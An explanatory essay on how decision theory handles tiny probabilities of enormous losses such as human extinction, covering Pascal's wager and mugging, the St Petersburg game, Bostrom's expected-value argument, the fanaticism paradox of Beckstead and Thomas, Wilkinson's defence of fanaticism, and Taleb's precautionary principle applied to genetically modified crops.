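# Tiny probabilities of existential catastrophe: expected value, precaution and the demand for a known mechanism

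## Expected value, existential risk and Pascal's mugging

Decision theorists and ethicists debate how much people should give up to avert a very unlikely but immensely bad outcome, such as human extinction. Some philosophers hold that a large enough loss justifies a large effort even when its probability is tiny. Others think this reasoning would justify efforts against far too many imagined dangers, since anyone can make up an enormous loss, and they would rather start with what people know about how the loss could happen. The question applies to asteroids, engineered diseases, nuclear war and artificial intelligence, but philosophers have worked out much of the debate using stranger cases, including Pascal's wager on God's existence and Pascal's mugging, in which an unarmed mugger promises an enormous reward in exchange for a wallet.

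### Expected value, credence and existential risk

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* introduces the basic idea with a walker who has to decide whether to take an umbrella. The probability of rain is 0.6. Staying dry with an umbrella to carry is worth 5 on the walker's scale, getting wet is worth 0, and staying dry with free hands is worth 10. Taking the umbrella yields 5 in any weather. Leaving it at home yields 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, so the walker should take it. The expected value of an option is a sum of this kind: the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. In symbols,

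EV(A) = Σ P(o given A) × V(o),

where A is the option, o ranges over its possible outcomes and V(o) is the value of each. Decision theorists usually write "utility" for value and speak of expected utility. That people ought to choose the option with the highest expected utility is the prevailing theory of how to choose means to one's ends, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022), though unbounded value and aversion to risk both make trouble for it.

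The size of the numbers matters as well as their order. Suppose the walker now values taking the umbrella at 4, getting wet at 2 and having free hands at 8. The ranking is the same as before, but leaving the umbrella now has an expected value of 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 8 = 4.4, which is higher than the 4 for taking it. So a person who holds that extinction would be the worst thing that could happen must also say how much worse it would be than the alternatives before anyone can calculate an expected value. In arguments about tiny probabilities, that number matters as much as the probability.

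In this debate, "probability" usually means credence, a degree of belief expressed as a probability, because there are no past human extinctions to count as a forecaster counts rainy days. Someone with a credence of 0.6 in rain is a little more confident of rain than of no rain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that theorists can also read the probabilities as objective chances, or as the degrees of belief that the evidence warrants. The difference is easy to overlook in everyday decisions, but it becomes serious when someone has a credence of one in a quadrillion and cannot say what evidence would make it one in a trillion instead.

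An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of the permanent loss of most of humanity's potential. *Extinction of the human species* (2025), a review of possible causes, follows the philosopher Nick Bostrom in counting a collapse from which civilisation never recovers, and some stranger dystopias, as losses of this second kind. Greaves observes in *Concepts of existential catastrophe* that humanity will die out eventually in any case, if only because of the heat death of the universe, so the catastrophe would be premature extinction. On this view, the loss includes the lives of those who die and the whole future that people would otherwise have had, and counting that future produces the very large numbers in this debate.

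The last term, mechanism, means a chain of causes that leads from present conditions to the harm, with theory or observation supporting each link. For example, a large asteroid on a collision course would strike the Earth and throw up dust, which would block sunlight and cause harvests to fail. People can disagree about how likely this is, or whether it would kill everyone, and still agree that it is a mechanism. A harm with a known mechanism may still be improbable, and a harm may be possible even if no mechanism is known, since things have happened by routes that nobody had thought of.

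### A bet on God and a game with a coin

Blaise Pascal, the seventeenth-century French mathematician, argued that it is prudent to believe in God even for someone who cannot tell whether God exists. In the version that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pascal's Wager* sets out, a person who wagers for God gains infinite value if God exists, while every other outcome is worth some finite amount. Let p be the person's credence that God exists and f the finite value of having wagered wrongly. The expected value of wagering for God is then

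∞ × p + f × (1 − p) = ∞,

and the expected value of wagering against is finite. The result is the same for every p above zero, provided that p is not infinitely small. Some critics reject the notion of infinite value, and others reply that the same reasoning would support belief in any number of rival gods.

The St Petersburg game reaches an infinite expected value without an infinite prize. Nicolaus Bernoulli raised the problem in a letter of 1713, using a die, and the mathematician Gabriel Cramér gave it its simpler form with a coin in 1728. In the modern telling, a player tosses a fair coin until it lands heads. Heads on the first toss pays $2, on the second $4, on the third $8, and so on, doubling each time. The probabilities halve as the prizes double, so the expected value is

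½ × 2 + ¼ × 4 + ⅛ × 8 + … = 1 + 1 + 1 + …,

which grows without limit. By this reckoning a player should be willing to pay any finite fee for one game. Yet the player has a three-in-four chance of winning no more than $4.

If the game stops after twenty tosses and pays nothing when no head has come up, its expected value is exactly $20. Half of that comes from games in which the first head arrives on the eleventh toss or later, and the chance of such a game is below one in a thousand. Allowing more tosses adds value only through outcomes that are rarer still.

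Cramér proposed that money matters less the more of it one has. He calculated that if a prize's value rises with the square root of the sum, his version of the game is worth only about 2.9 units. This solves the puzzle only for prizes fixed in money. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The St. Petersburg Paradox* explains, one can raise the prizes until each is worth twice as much to the player as the one before, and the expected value is infinite again. Nicolaus Bernoulli suspected that people neglect very unlikely outcomes, an idea with a long later history.

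The philosopher Richard Jeffrey made the more practical objection that whoever offers the game is a liar, since no bank could cover the prizes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a reply from Alan Hájek and Michael Smithson. Even if the player is nearly sure that the bank is lying, any credence above zero in its promise, multiplied by an infinite expected value, is still infinite, so the offer still beats every ordinary one.

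### The mugger's offer

In *Pascal's Mugging*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007), who writes about rationality and artificial intelligence, gave this difficulty a finite form and a name. He imagined a stranger who demands five dollars and threatens, if refused, to use "magic powers from outside the Matrix" to simulate and kill 3^^^^3 people. The arrows are a notation for very large numbers devised by the computer scientist Donald Knuth. One arrow is ordinary exponentiation, so 3^3 is 27. Two arrows give 3^^3, which is 3 to the power 27, or about 7.6 trillion. Three arrows give a tower of exponents (3 to the power 3 to the power 3, and so on) about 7.6 trillion threes high, and the mugger's number, with four arrows, is far larger.

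Yudkowsky explained why one influential way of assigning probabilities, Solomonoff induction, does not make larger threats correspondingly improbable. Solomonoff induction is a mathematical version of Occam's razor, the preference for simpler hypotheses. It gives each hypothesis a starting probability that halves with every extra bit in the shortest computer program that expresses it. A story about wizards outside our universe needs a long program, so its starting probability is extremely low, but the number 3^^^^3 needs only a short one. Adding an arrow lengthens the program by a few bits, which lowers the probability by a modest factor but raises the number of victims by a vastly larger one. The stakes can therefore grow faster than the probability shrinks, and anyone who multiplies the two will hand over the five dollars.

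Yudkowsky worried about how an AI would respond to the mugger. People dismiss the threat as ridiculous, but an AI that strictly calculated expected value would have no sense of the ridiculous to rely on, and a tiny chance of 3^^^^3 deaths could outweigh everything else in its calculations. Yudkowsky would not have paid the mugger himself. He said he would sooner doubt his own grasp of rationality, and he admitted that he had no satisfactory solution.

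Bostrom (2009), in *Pascal's mugging*, turned the threat into an offer and used numbers small enough for a reader to check. A mugger stops Pascal in a dark alley, but the mugger has forgotten his gun, so he offers to bring Pascal a larger sum tomorrow in return for his wallet now. Pascal puts the chance that the man will keep his word at one in a thousand. The mugger then offers 2,000 times the contents of the wallet, which at those odds gives an expected return of twice what Pascal would hand over.

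Pascal, whose wallet holds 10 livres, has a good answer. He might put the chance of receiving 100 livres at one in a thousand, but he rates the chance of receiving 20,000 much lower because he doubts that the mugger has so much money. His credence falls as the promised sum grows, and as long as it falls fast enough, no promise makes it worth handing over the wallet.

To get round this, the mugger claims magical powers that can deliver any finite amount of happiness. He asks for Pascal's credence that he both has these powers and will use them to keep any promise he makes that night, however extravagant. Pascal's credence is one in a quadrillion for the powers alone and one in 10 quadrillion for the powers together with the promise-keeping. Pascal has committed himself to this number before hearing how much the mugger will offer. He has also agreed that his values have no upper limit, that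 2,000 happy days are exactly twice as good as 1,000, and that he is not averse to risk and does not care less about the future.

What remains is arithmetic. The wallet is worth one happy day. A promise of 10 quadrillion happy days would be worth one day in expectation, so the trade would break even. The mugger offers 1,000 quadrillion:

(1 / 10 quadrillion) × 1,000 quadrillion = 100 happy days.

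Subtracting the one day that the wallet is worth leaves an expected gain of 99 days, which the mugger calls "nearly 100", and Pascal hands over the wallet.

### Why a finite prize is harder to refuse

Just before he pays, Pascal wonders whether he is confused about infinity, as critics of his wager say, but the mugger assures him that his own powers are "strictly finite". This removes the easiest replies to the wager. Someone who rejects infinite value as meaningless must still consider the mugger's offer of 1,000 quadrillion happy days. It is also easy to say that the infinite rewards promised by different gods cancel out, because an infinite reward multiplied by any positive probability is still infinite. Finite expected values cancel only if they are equal. Yudkowsky noted that if one story about 3^^^^3 lives is even slightly more probable than the opposite story, the difference will outweigh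 everything else at stake.

Pascal could keep his wallet in three ways. He can deny that value increases without limit, insist that his credence should have fallen as the promised reward grew, or stop choosing by expected value in cases like this one. Each option has a drawback, because the reasoning that lost him his wallet also gave the walker a good reason to take an umbrella.

Dylan Balfour's sequel, *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again* (2021), connects the mugging to real catastrophes. Bostrom's mugger calls himself an Operator of the Seventh Dimension, but Balfour's wants a pint and claims no magic. He relies on plausible facts about how long humanity's future could be, and on the minute but realistic chance that an everyday act could affect it. Arguments for reducing existential risk can take the same form, multiplying a vast number of future lives by a small change in probability.

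The likeness has limits. *Probabilities Small Enough To Ignore*, a 2015 blog post, criticizes the habit of calling any argument with low odds and high stakes a Pascal's mugging. The criticism is fair. People willingly insure against risks of around one in a thousand, and a risk of that size is ten trillion times more probable than the outcome for which Pascal gives up his wallet.

### Two reasons to fix on the worst outcome

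People who base their decisions on the worst case may do so for either of two reasons, and conflating them causes much confusion. Some multiply the probability of extinction by how bad it would be. They think it would be so bad that even a small probability outweighs most other considerations, and they would change their minds if the numbers changed. Others refuse to risk ruin, a loss from which there is no recovery, whatever the expected value.

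Maximising expected value and refusing to risk ruin can lead to different choices. Suppose that switching on a machine has a 99 per cent chance of doubling the value of humanity's future and a 1 per cent chance of ending it. If the future without the machine has a value of 1, switching it on has an expected value of 0.99 × 2 + 0.01 × 0 = 1.98. A person who maximises expected value and accepts those numbers switches it on. A person who refuses to risk ruin leaves it off, and would do so even if success would make the future a thousand times better.

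Bostrom's mugger offers Pascal a gain, and missing it would not ruin him, so an aversion to ruin gives him no reason to pay. Expected-value reasoning can give him one, because it counts a forgone gain the same as a loss of equal size. Putting a ceiling on value weakens the case for paying the mugger, but it does not affect the refusal to risk ruin, which does not depend on arbitrarily large values. However, nearly every act carries some minute chance of disaster, so people who refuse to risk ruin must say how large the chance has to be before they refuse.

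There is a different place to begin, which is to ask whether anyone knows of anything that could cause the outcome. The mugger's evidence for his powers is a pale face, dark eyes and black clothes. He describes no process that would turn a wallet into happy days, and on this approach Pascal should have asked for one before he agreed to name a credence at all. Whether that is a better question than the size of the stakes, or only a rough way of estimating the probability, is what divides many of the people in this debate. Six views have come out of it:

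- Enormous stakes really can outweigh tiny probabilities, and whoever accepts the multiplication should accept where it leads.
- Some losses allow no recovery, and a person or a society should refuse to risk them whatever the expected value.
- A possible harm has a claim on action only when someone can point to a mechanism that would bring it about.
- Decision-makers should treat small enough probabilities as zero, or else put a limit on how much value any outcome can have.
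- The rule is sound but the estimates are not, which is roughly the advice of the friend in Russell (2022), in *Planning for Pascal's Mugging*, who tells Pascal to allow for mistakes about his own expected utilities.
- The risks that matter in practice are not tiny in the mugger's sense, and the case for working on them differs little from the case for voting in an election, a comparison that the EA Forum's *Pascal's mugging* draws.

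## The case that enormous stakes outweigh tiny probabilities

Four years after writing a dialogue in which a mugger persuades Pascal to hand over his wallet, Bostrom published a similar calculation about human extinction, this time as a serious argument. The enormous number came from astronomy instead of a mugger's promise. Other philosophers have since found arguments for similar conclusions that do not assume expected value theory. These are harder to dismiss, because anyone who rejects the conclusion has to give up a principle that seems more plausible than the conclusion seems absurd.

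### Bostrom's 10^52 lives

Bostrom's *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013) begins with a modest estimate of how many future lives extinction would prevent. If the Earth stays habitable for another billion years and can support a billion people at a time, there is room for 10^16 (ten million billion) more lives of about a century each. Lowering the risk of extinction by a millionth of one percentage point is then worth a hundred million lives in expectation (10^16 × 10^-8 = 10^8).

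Bostrom's larger estimate includes other stars. The assumptions in his notes imply about 3 × 10^19 usable stars within reach. He supposed that each star could power computers running 10^42 operations a second for 5 billion years, and that a human mind needs 10^17 operations a second, so each star could support 10^25 simulated minds at once. Together, the stars would yield about 10^54 years of experience, or 10^52 lives of ordinary length. He called this a lower bound, but for the sake of argument he gave it only a 1 per cent chance of being correct. He then considered a reduction in existential risk of "one billionth of one billionth of one percentage point".

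The multiplication goes as follows:

- Expected future lives: 10^52 × 0.01 = 10^50.
- Reduction in risk: 10^-9 × 10^-9 × 10^-2 = 10^-20.
- Expected lives gained: 10^50 × 10^-20 = 10^30.

Bostrom gives a different answer, writing that the reduction is worth "a hundred billion times as much as a billion human lives", which is 10^11 × 10^9 = 10^20. On his own assumptions, this is too low by a factor of ten billion. Readers on the EA Forum noticed the discrepancy in a thread called *help me understand this expected value calculation*, where one of them called it a minor factor. A missing "billionth" doesn't explain the discrepancy, since adding one would bring the answer to 10^21, not 10^20.

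The slip makes his case look weaker than it is on his own numbers. Correcting it does not change his conclusion, but it does show how little the conclusion depends on the inputs. Someone who gave the 10^52 figure a chance of one in 10^22, instead of one in a hundred, would still get an expected gain of ten billion lives. Supporters can take this as a sign that the argument is robust, but it is also a reason for unease, because almost no evidence about the future could lower that probability enough to matter.

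The tiny number in this calculation is the reduction in risk. Bostrom did not think the risk itself was tiny, and he reported that people who had examined the question typically put it at 10 to 20 per cent for this century. He also stated the conclusion more carefully than people who repeat it sometimes do. He wrote that "one might consequently argue" that even the tiniest reduction is worth more than saving a billion lives for certain, and he added in a note that extremely small chances raise unresolved problems.

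Nick Bostrom argued that the expected loss from existential catastrophe is large enough to justify a rule of thumb for people acting out of impersonal concern for humanity. The rule, which he called maxipok, is to maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome without an existential catastrophe. He distinguished it from maximin, which chooses the option with the least bad worst outcome. Since no option removes existential risk completely, he argued, a follower of maximin would have to plan for imminent extinction and might as well enjoy the present. Maxipok rests on multiplying the probability of catastrophe by the size of the loss, so a person who thought the future was worth much less would have less reason to follow it.

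### The devil's 50,000 offers

A critic of Bostrom can refuse to multiply probabilities by values, but Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, give an argument that still applies to such a critic. God gives a dying woman a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives ten years with probability 0.999, and she accepts. He then offers a hundred years at 0.999 of that probability, and she accepts again, since ten times as much life seems well worth a 0.1 per cent cut in her chances. She keeps accepting offers on the same terms, and after an hour she has made 50,000 exchanges.

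| Exchanges | Years of happy life | Chance that the ticket works |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 10 | 0.999 |
| 2 | 100 | about 0.998 |
| 693 | 10^693 | just under 0.5 |
| 4,603 | 10^4,603 | just under 0.01 |
| 50,000 | 10^50,000 | about 2 in 10^22 |

She dies that night. Each exchange looked like an improvement, but the last ticket looks far worse than the first. Beckstead and Thomas show that the difficulty is general. Every theory for ranking uncertain prospects must have at least one of these features:

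- Fanaticism, which they call recklessness. For any sure good, however large, and any probability above zero, however small, there is some larger finite good such that the small chance of it is better.
- Timidity. In at least one case, no finite increase in the size of a good can make up for a slight drop in its probability, and there is such a case however strictly one defines "slight".
- Intransitivity. A can be better than B, and B better than C, without A being better than C.

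The proof is short and never multiplies a value by a probability. If a theory is not timid, a large enough payoff can more than make up for a slight reduction in any probability. A finite number of such reductions leads from certainty to any probability above zero. If "better than" is transitive, the prospect at the end is better than the one at the start, which is fanaticism.

The series of exchanges has no obvious stopping place, because probability runs smoothly from one to zero with no clear line between high and low. Similar arguments about the quality of life leave some room for a stopping place, since there may be a real break between a good life and a barely tolerable one. Beckstead and Thomas say little about rejecting transitivity, which other philosophers have explored at length. Someone who rejected it could accept every exchange the devil offers and still hold that her last ticket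 was no better than her first.

Ordinary aversion to risk does not help her either. Cramér's square-root rule, for example, sets no ceiling on value, so a large enough prize still makes up for any small probability. The philosopher Lara Buchak's theory allows cautious people to give improbable good outcomes less weight than their probabilities. If the woman squares each probability, a chance of one in a thousand counts as one in a million, but she still prefers that chance to the sure thing when the prize is worth more than a million times as much. Of the approaches that Beckstead and Thomas consider, the ones that stop the sequence either limit value (or the utility that stands in for it) or give very small probabilities almost no weight.

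### What timidity costs

Most people first think that the woman should have said no at some point. Beckstead and Thomas test this with a raffle that has one chance in ten of saving 1,000 lives. An alteration to the raffle would make a winning ticket save 10,000 lives in 99 cases out of 100 and 999 lives in the remaining case. This looks like a clear improvement. Each later alteration multiplies the larger number by ten and reduces the smaller number by one. After 1,000 alterations, the raffle saves 10^1,003 lives with probability 0.099 and otherwise saves nobody.

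A timid person who thinks this raffle is no better than the original must object to one of the alterations. Yet each alteration carried only a one-in-a-thousand risk of losing a single life, in exchange for a far more likely tenfold gain.

Timidity also makes a choice depend on places that nobody can affect. Suppose there is a small probability p that n happy people live in a distant galaxy, whatever anyone does here. On Earth we have two options. The first creates n happy people with a separate probability q, which is less than a trillionth of p. The second creates N happy people, a trillion times as many, if and only if the distant people exist, and so with probability p. The second option looks far better, since it offers a trillion times as many lives at more than a trillion times the probability.

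Once the distant people are counted, one option yields a total of n people with probability p + q, and the other yields a total of n + N with probability p. Choosing the larger total means accepting a very slightly lower probability, and on a timid theory there is some case of this form in which the larger total is not better. If a timid theory puts a ceiling on value, wonderful events in remote galaxies long ago could have brought the universe so close to that ceiling that lifting hundreds of millions of people out of extreme poverty would add almost nothing. Beckstead and Thomas find that hard to believe.

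The dilemma also arises for harms, which matters in a debate about catastrophe. In the working paper *A Paradox for Tiny Probabilities and Enormous Values*, Beckstead and Thomas (2020) describe someone who is fanatical about bad outcomes and prefers 1,000 years of suffering for certain to a one-in-a-trillion chance of suffering for some much longer period. A timid person would keep a risk of very long suffering rather than accept a slightly higher risk of far less suffering. Beckstead and Thomas think timidity is especially hard to defend for harms, since a further year of misery does not seem less bad because many came before it.

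They do not conclude that everyone should become a fanatic. Fanaticism has drawbacks, including that a fanatic prefers any chance of an infinite payoff, however small, to any certain finite good. But their argument shows that refusing the devil's offer has drawbacks too.

### Wilkinson's defence of fanaticism

The philosopher Hayden Wilkinson accepts the conclusion. His paper *In Defense of Fanaticism* (2022) describes a donor choosing which of two charities to give $2,000. One would buy bednets and certainly prevent one death from malaria. The other does research on computing with positronium, an exotic form of matter that the physicist Freeman Dyson proposed as a home for minds in the very distant future. The research will almost certainly come to nothing, but there is a minute chance that the donation would lead to infinitely many blissful lives. Wilkinson thinks it better to fund the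 research, and he would say the same if the number of lives were finite but large enough.

Philosophers who accept that enormous stakes can outweigh tiny probabilities usually do so because expected value theory requires it. Wilkinson wants to argue from premises that a person could accept without accepting that theory. He assumes throughout that an outcome is better the more total value it contains, and that "better than" is transitive. His first argument resembles the devil's offers. Its premise, Minimal Trade-Offs, is that there is some fixed proportion such that, whenever the probability of a good is cut by that proportion, a big enough increase in its size can compensate. Wilkinson admits that a critic might reject this premise without much regret, so he does not rely on it.

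He next turns to Scale Independence, the principle that if one gamble is at least as good as another, it remains so when every payoff in both is multiplied by the same positive number. Suppose a critic would not give up 1,000 sure lives for a one-in-a-million chance of saving any number of people, but would give up one sure life for such a chance. If every payoff in the second choice is multiplied by 1,000, she has to refuse the scaled-up version of a gamble she accepted, which violates the principle.

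If she would not give up even the smallest sure benefit, she must accept an abrupt break somewhere between one in a million and certainty. There must be two probabilities, as close together as we like, such that no benefit at the lower one, not even an astronomical number of lives, is better than even the smallest benefit at the higher one. People who put a ceiling on value usually reject Scale Independence, and people who ignore small probabilities accept the abrupt break.

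I would not call either result fatal for the critic.

A cautious person may well take a gamble for small stakes and refuse the same gamble for large ones. Wilkinson replies that this makes sense for money or apples, which matter less the more of them one has, but not for value itself, since each additional unit of value is by definition worth the same. This reply is strong against a critic who says that each additional life counts for less, but weaker against one who counts every life equally and is still wary of gambling on tiny probabilities.

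Wilkinson puts most weight on his arguments about remote facts. They resemble an older objection to the view that what matters is the average happiness of everyone who ever lives. On that view, whether it is good to have a child depends partly on how happy the ancient Egyptians were, so a couple might need to study Egyptology before deciding. Wilkinson shows that people who reject fanaticism have a similar problem. His premise, Background Independence, is that adding the same fixed amount of value to every outcome of two gambles does not change which is better. If this is false, the better of two charities can depend on how well life went in ancient Egypt, which no donation can alter.

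Even if the critic accepts Background Independence, the difficulty returns because nobody knows exactly how much value ancient Egypt contained. The argument uses stochastic dominance, the principle that one option is better than another if it is at least as likely to reach any given level of total value and more likely to reach some level. Few decision theorists would deny this principle.

Let the safe option yield v for certain, and let the risky one yield a vast prize V with a tiny probability e and nothing otherwise. Pick any level of total value u, and divide the possible values of ancient Egypt into three ranges:

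- B1 is the probability that Egypt's value was below u − v.
- B2 is the probability that it was between u − v and u.
- B3 is the probability that it was u or more.

With the safe option, the total reaches u with probability B2 + B3. With the risky option, the probability is roughly e + (1 − e) × B3, if the prize is big enough to carry the total past u. The risky option is more likely to reach u whenever B2 is no larger than e × B1. For some spreads of uncertainty, this holds at every level u, and stochastic dominance then favours the risky option, even for a critic who would have judged it no better if she had known the facts about Egypt.

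The spread has to be wide, with tails that thin out slowly. A Cauchy distribution works if its scale is at least v / e, but a bell curve's tails thin out too quickly. For one sure life against a one-in-a-million chance, that means giving even odds that Egypt's value lies more than a million lives away from the middle estimate. This sounds excessive for Egypt, and Wilkinson grants that historians may know enough to rule it out, but it is less excessive for the whole universe. He cites the philosopher Christian Tarsney, who argues that reasonable uncertainty about life on other planets has the right shape for many gambles with odds of one in a billion or better. If Tarsney is correct, people who reject fanaticism will often have to make the same choice as a fanatic.

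Wilkinson's last case replaces Egypt with the ancient Indus Valley, about which archaeologists know less and could learn more. The critic knows that years of excavation would settle her uncertainty about the Indus Valley, and that whatever the excavators found, she would then judge the risky option no better than the safe one. Until then, she must still prefer the risky option because she is uncertain. Wilkinson finds this more absurd than fanaticism.

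Fanatics who value the St Petersburg game at its infinite expected value face a similar problem. Every prize in the game is finite, so a player knows in advance that, whatever she wins, she will want to trade it for a new ticket. Fanatics and their opponents therefore both sometimes make choices that they know they would revise on learning more. Wilkinson's case weakens the claim that rejecting fanaticism is plain common sense, but it does not show that fanaticism is the only coherent position.

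### Whether the conclusion is simply absurd

Many people find the conclusion so incredible that they feel no need to examine the premises. In Wilkinson's example, the research might have one chance in 10^100 of succeeding, and the money might otherwise save a billion lives. The fanatic still funds the research and lets a billion people die, almost certainly for nothing. Wilkinson says that he, too, intuitively recoils from this.

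He answers that intuition is a poor guide to such cases. In one study he cites, jurors were as likely to convict on fingerprint evidence with a false-positive rate of one in 100 as on evidence with a rate of one in a million. In another, many respondents thought an operation with a 1 per cent chance of permanent harm was no worse than one with no risk. In a third study, subjects would pay nothing to insure against a 1 per cent chance of a catastrophic loss. If people treat 1 per cent as zero, they will surely treat 10^-100 as zero too, so their confidence that it deserves no weight is not good evidence that it deserves none.

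Bostrom thinks that moral feeling responds weakly to the number of people affected. He quotes Yudkowsky's observation that extinction seems to set off a different way of thinking, in which people who would never hurt a child sometimes say that humanity may not deserve to survive. Someone who cannot feel the difference between a billion deaths and 10^30 will naturally think that a minute probability is reason enough to dismiss the risk.

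The psychological findings are a good reason to distrust a snap verdict against fanaticism, but they do not show that the verdict is wrong, and they also weaken some of the fanatic's premises. The devil's victim has to judge that 10^50,000 years are worth a slightly greater risk than 10^49,999 years, and nobody has reliable intuitions about either number. If intuitions about huge payoffs are worthless, Minimal Trade-Offs loses much of its support, as does the objection to fanaticism. Scale Independence and Background Independence keep more of their support, because one can find them plausible by thinking about two lives or ten.

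### When the expected value does not exist

A more technical objection is that the sum Bostrom wanted to calculate may have no answer. Wilkinson (2026), in *The Unexpected Value of the Future*, raises it himself. He sets infinite outcomes aside, because a gamble can lack an expected value even when every possible payoff is finite. His simplest example is the Agnesi game, in which the payoff v can be any number, positive or negative, with probability density

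p(v) = 1 / (π(1 + v²)).

The game has no expected value, even though the curve is symmetrical around zero. The payoffs between 0 and X contribute ln(1 + X²) / (2π) to the sum, which is about 4.4 when X is a million and 8.8 when X is a trillion, and grows without limit. The negative payoffs contribute an equally unlimited loss, and infinity minus infinity has no definite value. Expected value theory therefore cannot rank the game against anything, including a second copy of itself.

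Wilkinson argues that humanity's future may be a gamble of this kind. He considers a period too distant for present evidence to support specific predictions. Suppose that by then life has spread to clusters of settlements, and the expansion of the universe has carried them too far apart for a disaster in one to reach another. Each cluster is at least as likely to found a new one as to die out. The total value of the future then depends on how many years the clusters last in total and on whether life in them is good or bad. The resulting distribution, which Wilkinson calls the Aquila game, has tails so heavy that its expected value is undefined.

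The model is speculative, but Wilkinson's argument requires only a very small credence in it, because a gamble that includes any chance of the Aquila game also lacks an expected value. Critics may object that growth cannot continue forever, or that some physical catastrophe might destroy every cluster at once. Wilkinson replies that they cannot be certain of either. For someone who relies only on expected value theory, saving a child would be no better than leaving the child to die, because neither option has a defined expected value.

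One way out is to adopt an attitude to risk that shrinks the influence of extreme outcomes. Wilkinson prefers a repair that keeps the multiplication, which he calls Invariant Value Theory. It works in three steps:

1. Line up the possible outcomes from worst to best, and leave out a small fraction ε of the probability at each end.
2. Calculate the expected value of what remains.
3. Let ε shrink towards zero at both ends at the same speed, and see whether the answer settles on a number.

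Wilkinson's method gives the Agnesi and Aquila games a value of zero. If saving the child adds an amount s to every outcome, the value rises by s, so saving the child is better. To compare more complicated options, Wilkinson pairs the outcomes at the same place in each line and adds up the differences in the same way. Where an ordinary expected value exists, his method agrees with it.

The repair violates Independence, the principle that mixing two options with the same third option, in the same proportions, should not change which of the two is better. Independence is one of the standard axioms behind expected value theory, so the fanatic gives up part of the usual justification for multiplying value by probability. Wilkinson answers that any theory that keeps Independence here would have to violate some other plausible condition. Critics might also call it arbitrary to trim both ends equally,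 since trimming one end faster could give a different total. Wilkinson replies that only equal trimming gives every symmetrical gamble the value at its centre.

With the repair, the stakes count for even more than in Bostrom's calculation. If the far future is more likely to be good than bad, then any increase in the probability that it happens, however slight, is better than any finite benefit to people alive now. This conclusion doesn't require an estimate of the number of future lives, such as 10^52. Wilkinson calls the result only suggestive, because the true distribution may be better behaved than the one in his model or too badly behaved even for his method.

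The result also depends on whether the future is expected to be good or bad overall. If good and bad futures are exactly balanced, the method gives no reason to prefer survival to extinction, and if misery is more likely than happiness, it favours leaving the risk of extinction alone. A slight change in someone's opinion about whether lives in the distant future will be worth living can therefore turn an overwhelming case for a minute reduction in risk into a case against it.

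## The case for avoiding ruin whatever the expected value

A person can refuse to risk human extinction without estimating how many lives the future holds or whether they will be worth living. Gamblers are familiar with this reasoning, because a player who loses everything cannot keep playing to win it back. Nassim Taleb, a former options trader who writes about risk, has done much to turn it into a rule for public policy. The lawyer Cass Sunstein, the economist Martin Weitzman and the philosopher Huw Price give similar-sounding advice, but they rely much more on multiplying stakes by probabilities.

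### How small risks add up

Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014), in *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)*, count the extinction of a species as ruin, just like a gambler's loss of his whole fortune. Their main argument is about repetition. Someone takes a tiny risk of ruin, survives, and reasons that a risk worth taking once is worth taking again. If p is the chance of ruin each time, the chance of surviving once is 1 − p, and the chance of surviving n independent exposures is (1 − p)^n. The chance of ruin at some point is therefore

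1 − (1 − p)^n.

For a risk of one in ten thousand, the formula gives these results:

| Exposures | Chance of ruin by then |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01% |
| 100 | 1% |
| 1,000 | 9.5% |
| 6,932 | 50% |
| 10,000 | 63% |
| 46,050 | 99% |

Taleb and colleagues conclude that we must treat any genuine risk of total ruin "as if it were inevitable". The formula does not support so strong a conclusion, because the probability of ruin approaches certainty only if people keep taking the same risk indefinitely. The argument is therefore much stronger against a repeated risk than against a single one. A society that takes a one-in-ten-thousand risk only once has 9,999 chances in 10,000 of surviving it. If the risk starts at one in ten thousand and halves with each exposure, the total probability of ruin stays below two in ten thousand, however many exposures there are.

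Both views can account for how repeated risks add up, but they disagree about the machine that would probably double the value of humanity's future but might end it. Someone who maximises expected value always has a reason to run it again. If each run has a 1 per cent chance of ending humanity, then after 100 runs the expected value is about 5 × 10^29 times what it was at the start, and the chance that humanity still exists is 37 per cent. After 459 runs that chance is below 1 per cent. The dying woman who accepted the devil's 50,000 offers made the same kind of trade, and she would have turned down the first one if she had refused to risk ruin.

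Taleb and colleagues' second argument is weaker. They measure a harm by adding up the destruction over all the time it lasts. Extinction lasts forever, so they count its harm as infinite and conclude that no finite benefit can outweigh any chance of it, however small. They present this as a reason to abandon cost-benefit analysis, but it is Pascal's wager with an infinite loss in place of the infinite reward. It also gives no reason to prefer a one-in-ten-trillion chance of ruin to a one-in-ten chance, because the expected harm is infinite in both cases. And if humanity must die out eventually, as Greaves points out, then dying out early would lose a very long but finite future.

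A response on the sceptics' site The NESS (2014) accepts "essentially" zero tolerance for risks of human extinction but rejects the idea that every permanent harm is infinitely bad. That seems the better position, because refusing to risk ruin is easier to defend without assuming infinite harm.

Refusing every risk of ruin needs a limit, or it would rule out crossing the road. Taleb and colleagues confine the refusal to harms that could spread through a whole system. A pedestrian's death does not cause other pedestrians to die, so ordinary risk management is enough. They also treat the risk from ordinary natural variation as practically zero, because life has survived trillions of such variations over 3 billion years.

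### Genetically modified crops

Taleb and colleagues apply their rule to genetically modified crops, which they would severely limit. Modified plants cross with wild ones, and nobody can then separate the two. Farmers plant the same few crops over enormous areas, and by 2014 modified varieties made up almost 90 per cent of American corn and 94 per cent of American soybeans. Under traditional breeding, a harmful variety tends to die out where it first appears, but an engineered one can reach much of the food supply before anyone notices a fault. Taleb and colleagues compare the argument that modified crops prevent famine to urging poor people to play Russian roulette for money. Their rule doesn't cover small-scale nuclear power, because the damage from an accident is local and well studied.

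Plant scientists replied that there is no plausible way for the feared catastrophe to happen. Parrott Lab, a plant laboratory at the University of Georgia, understands the scenario as modified genes spreading into other crops, the whole world planting the resulting variety, and a new disease destroying it. The lab knows of no way for genes to spread on that scale. No crop variety grows everywhere, and few if any plant diseases occur everywhere. A conventionally bred plant could in theory cause the same disaster, so the scenario gives no special reason to fear genetic engineering.

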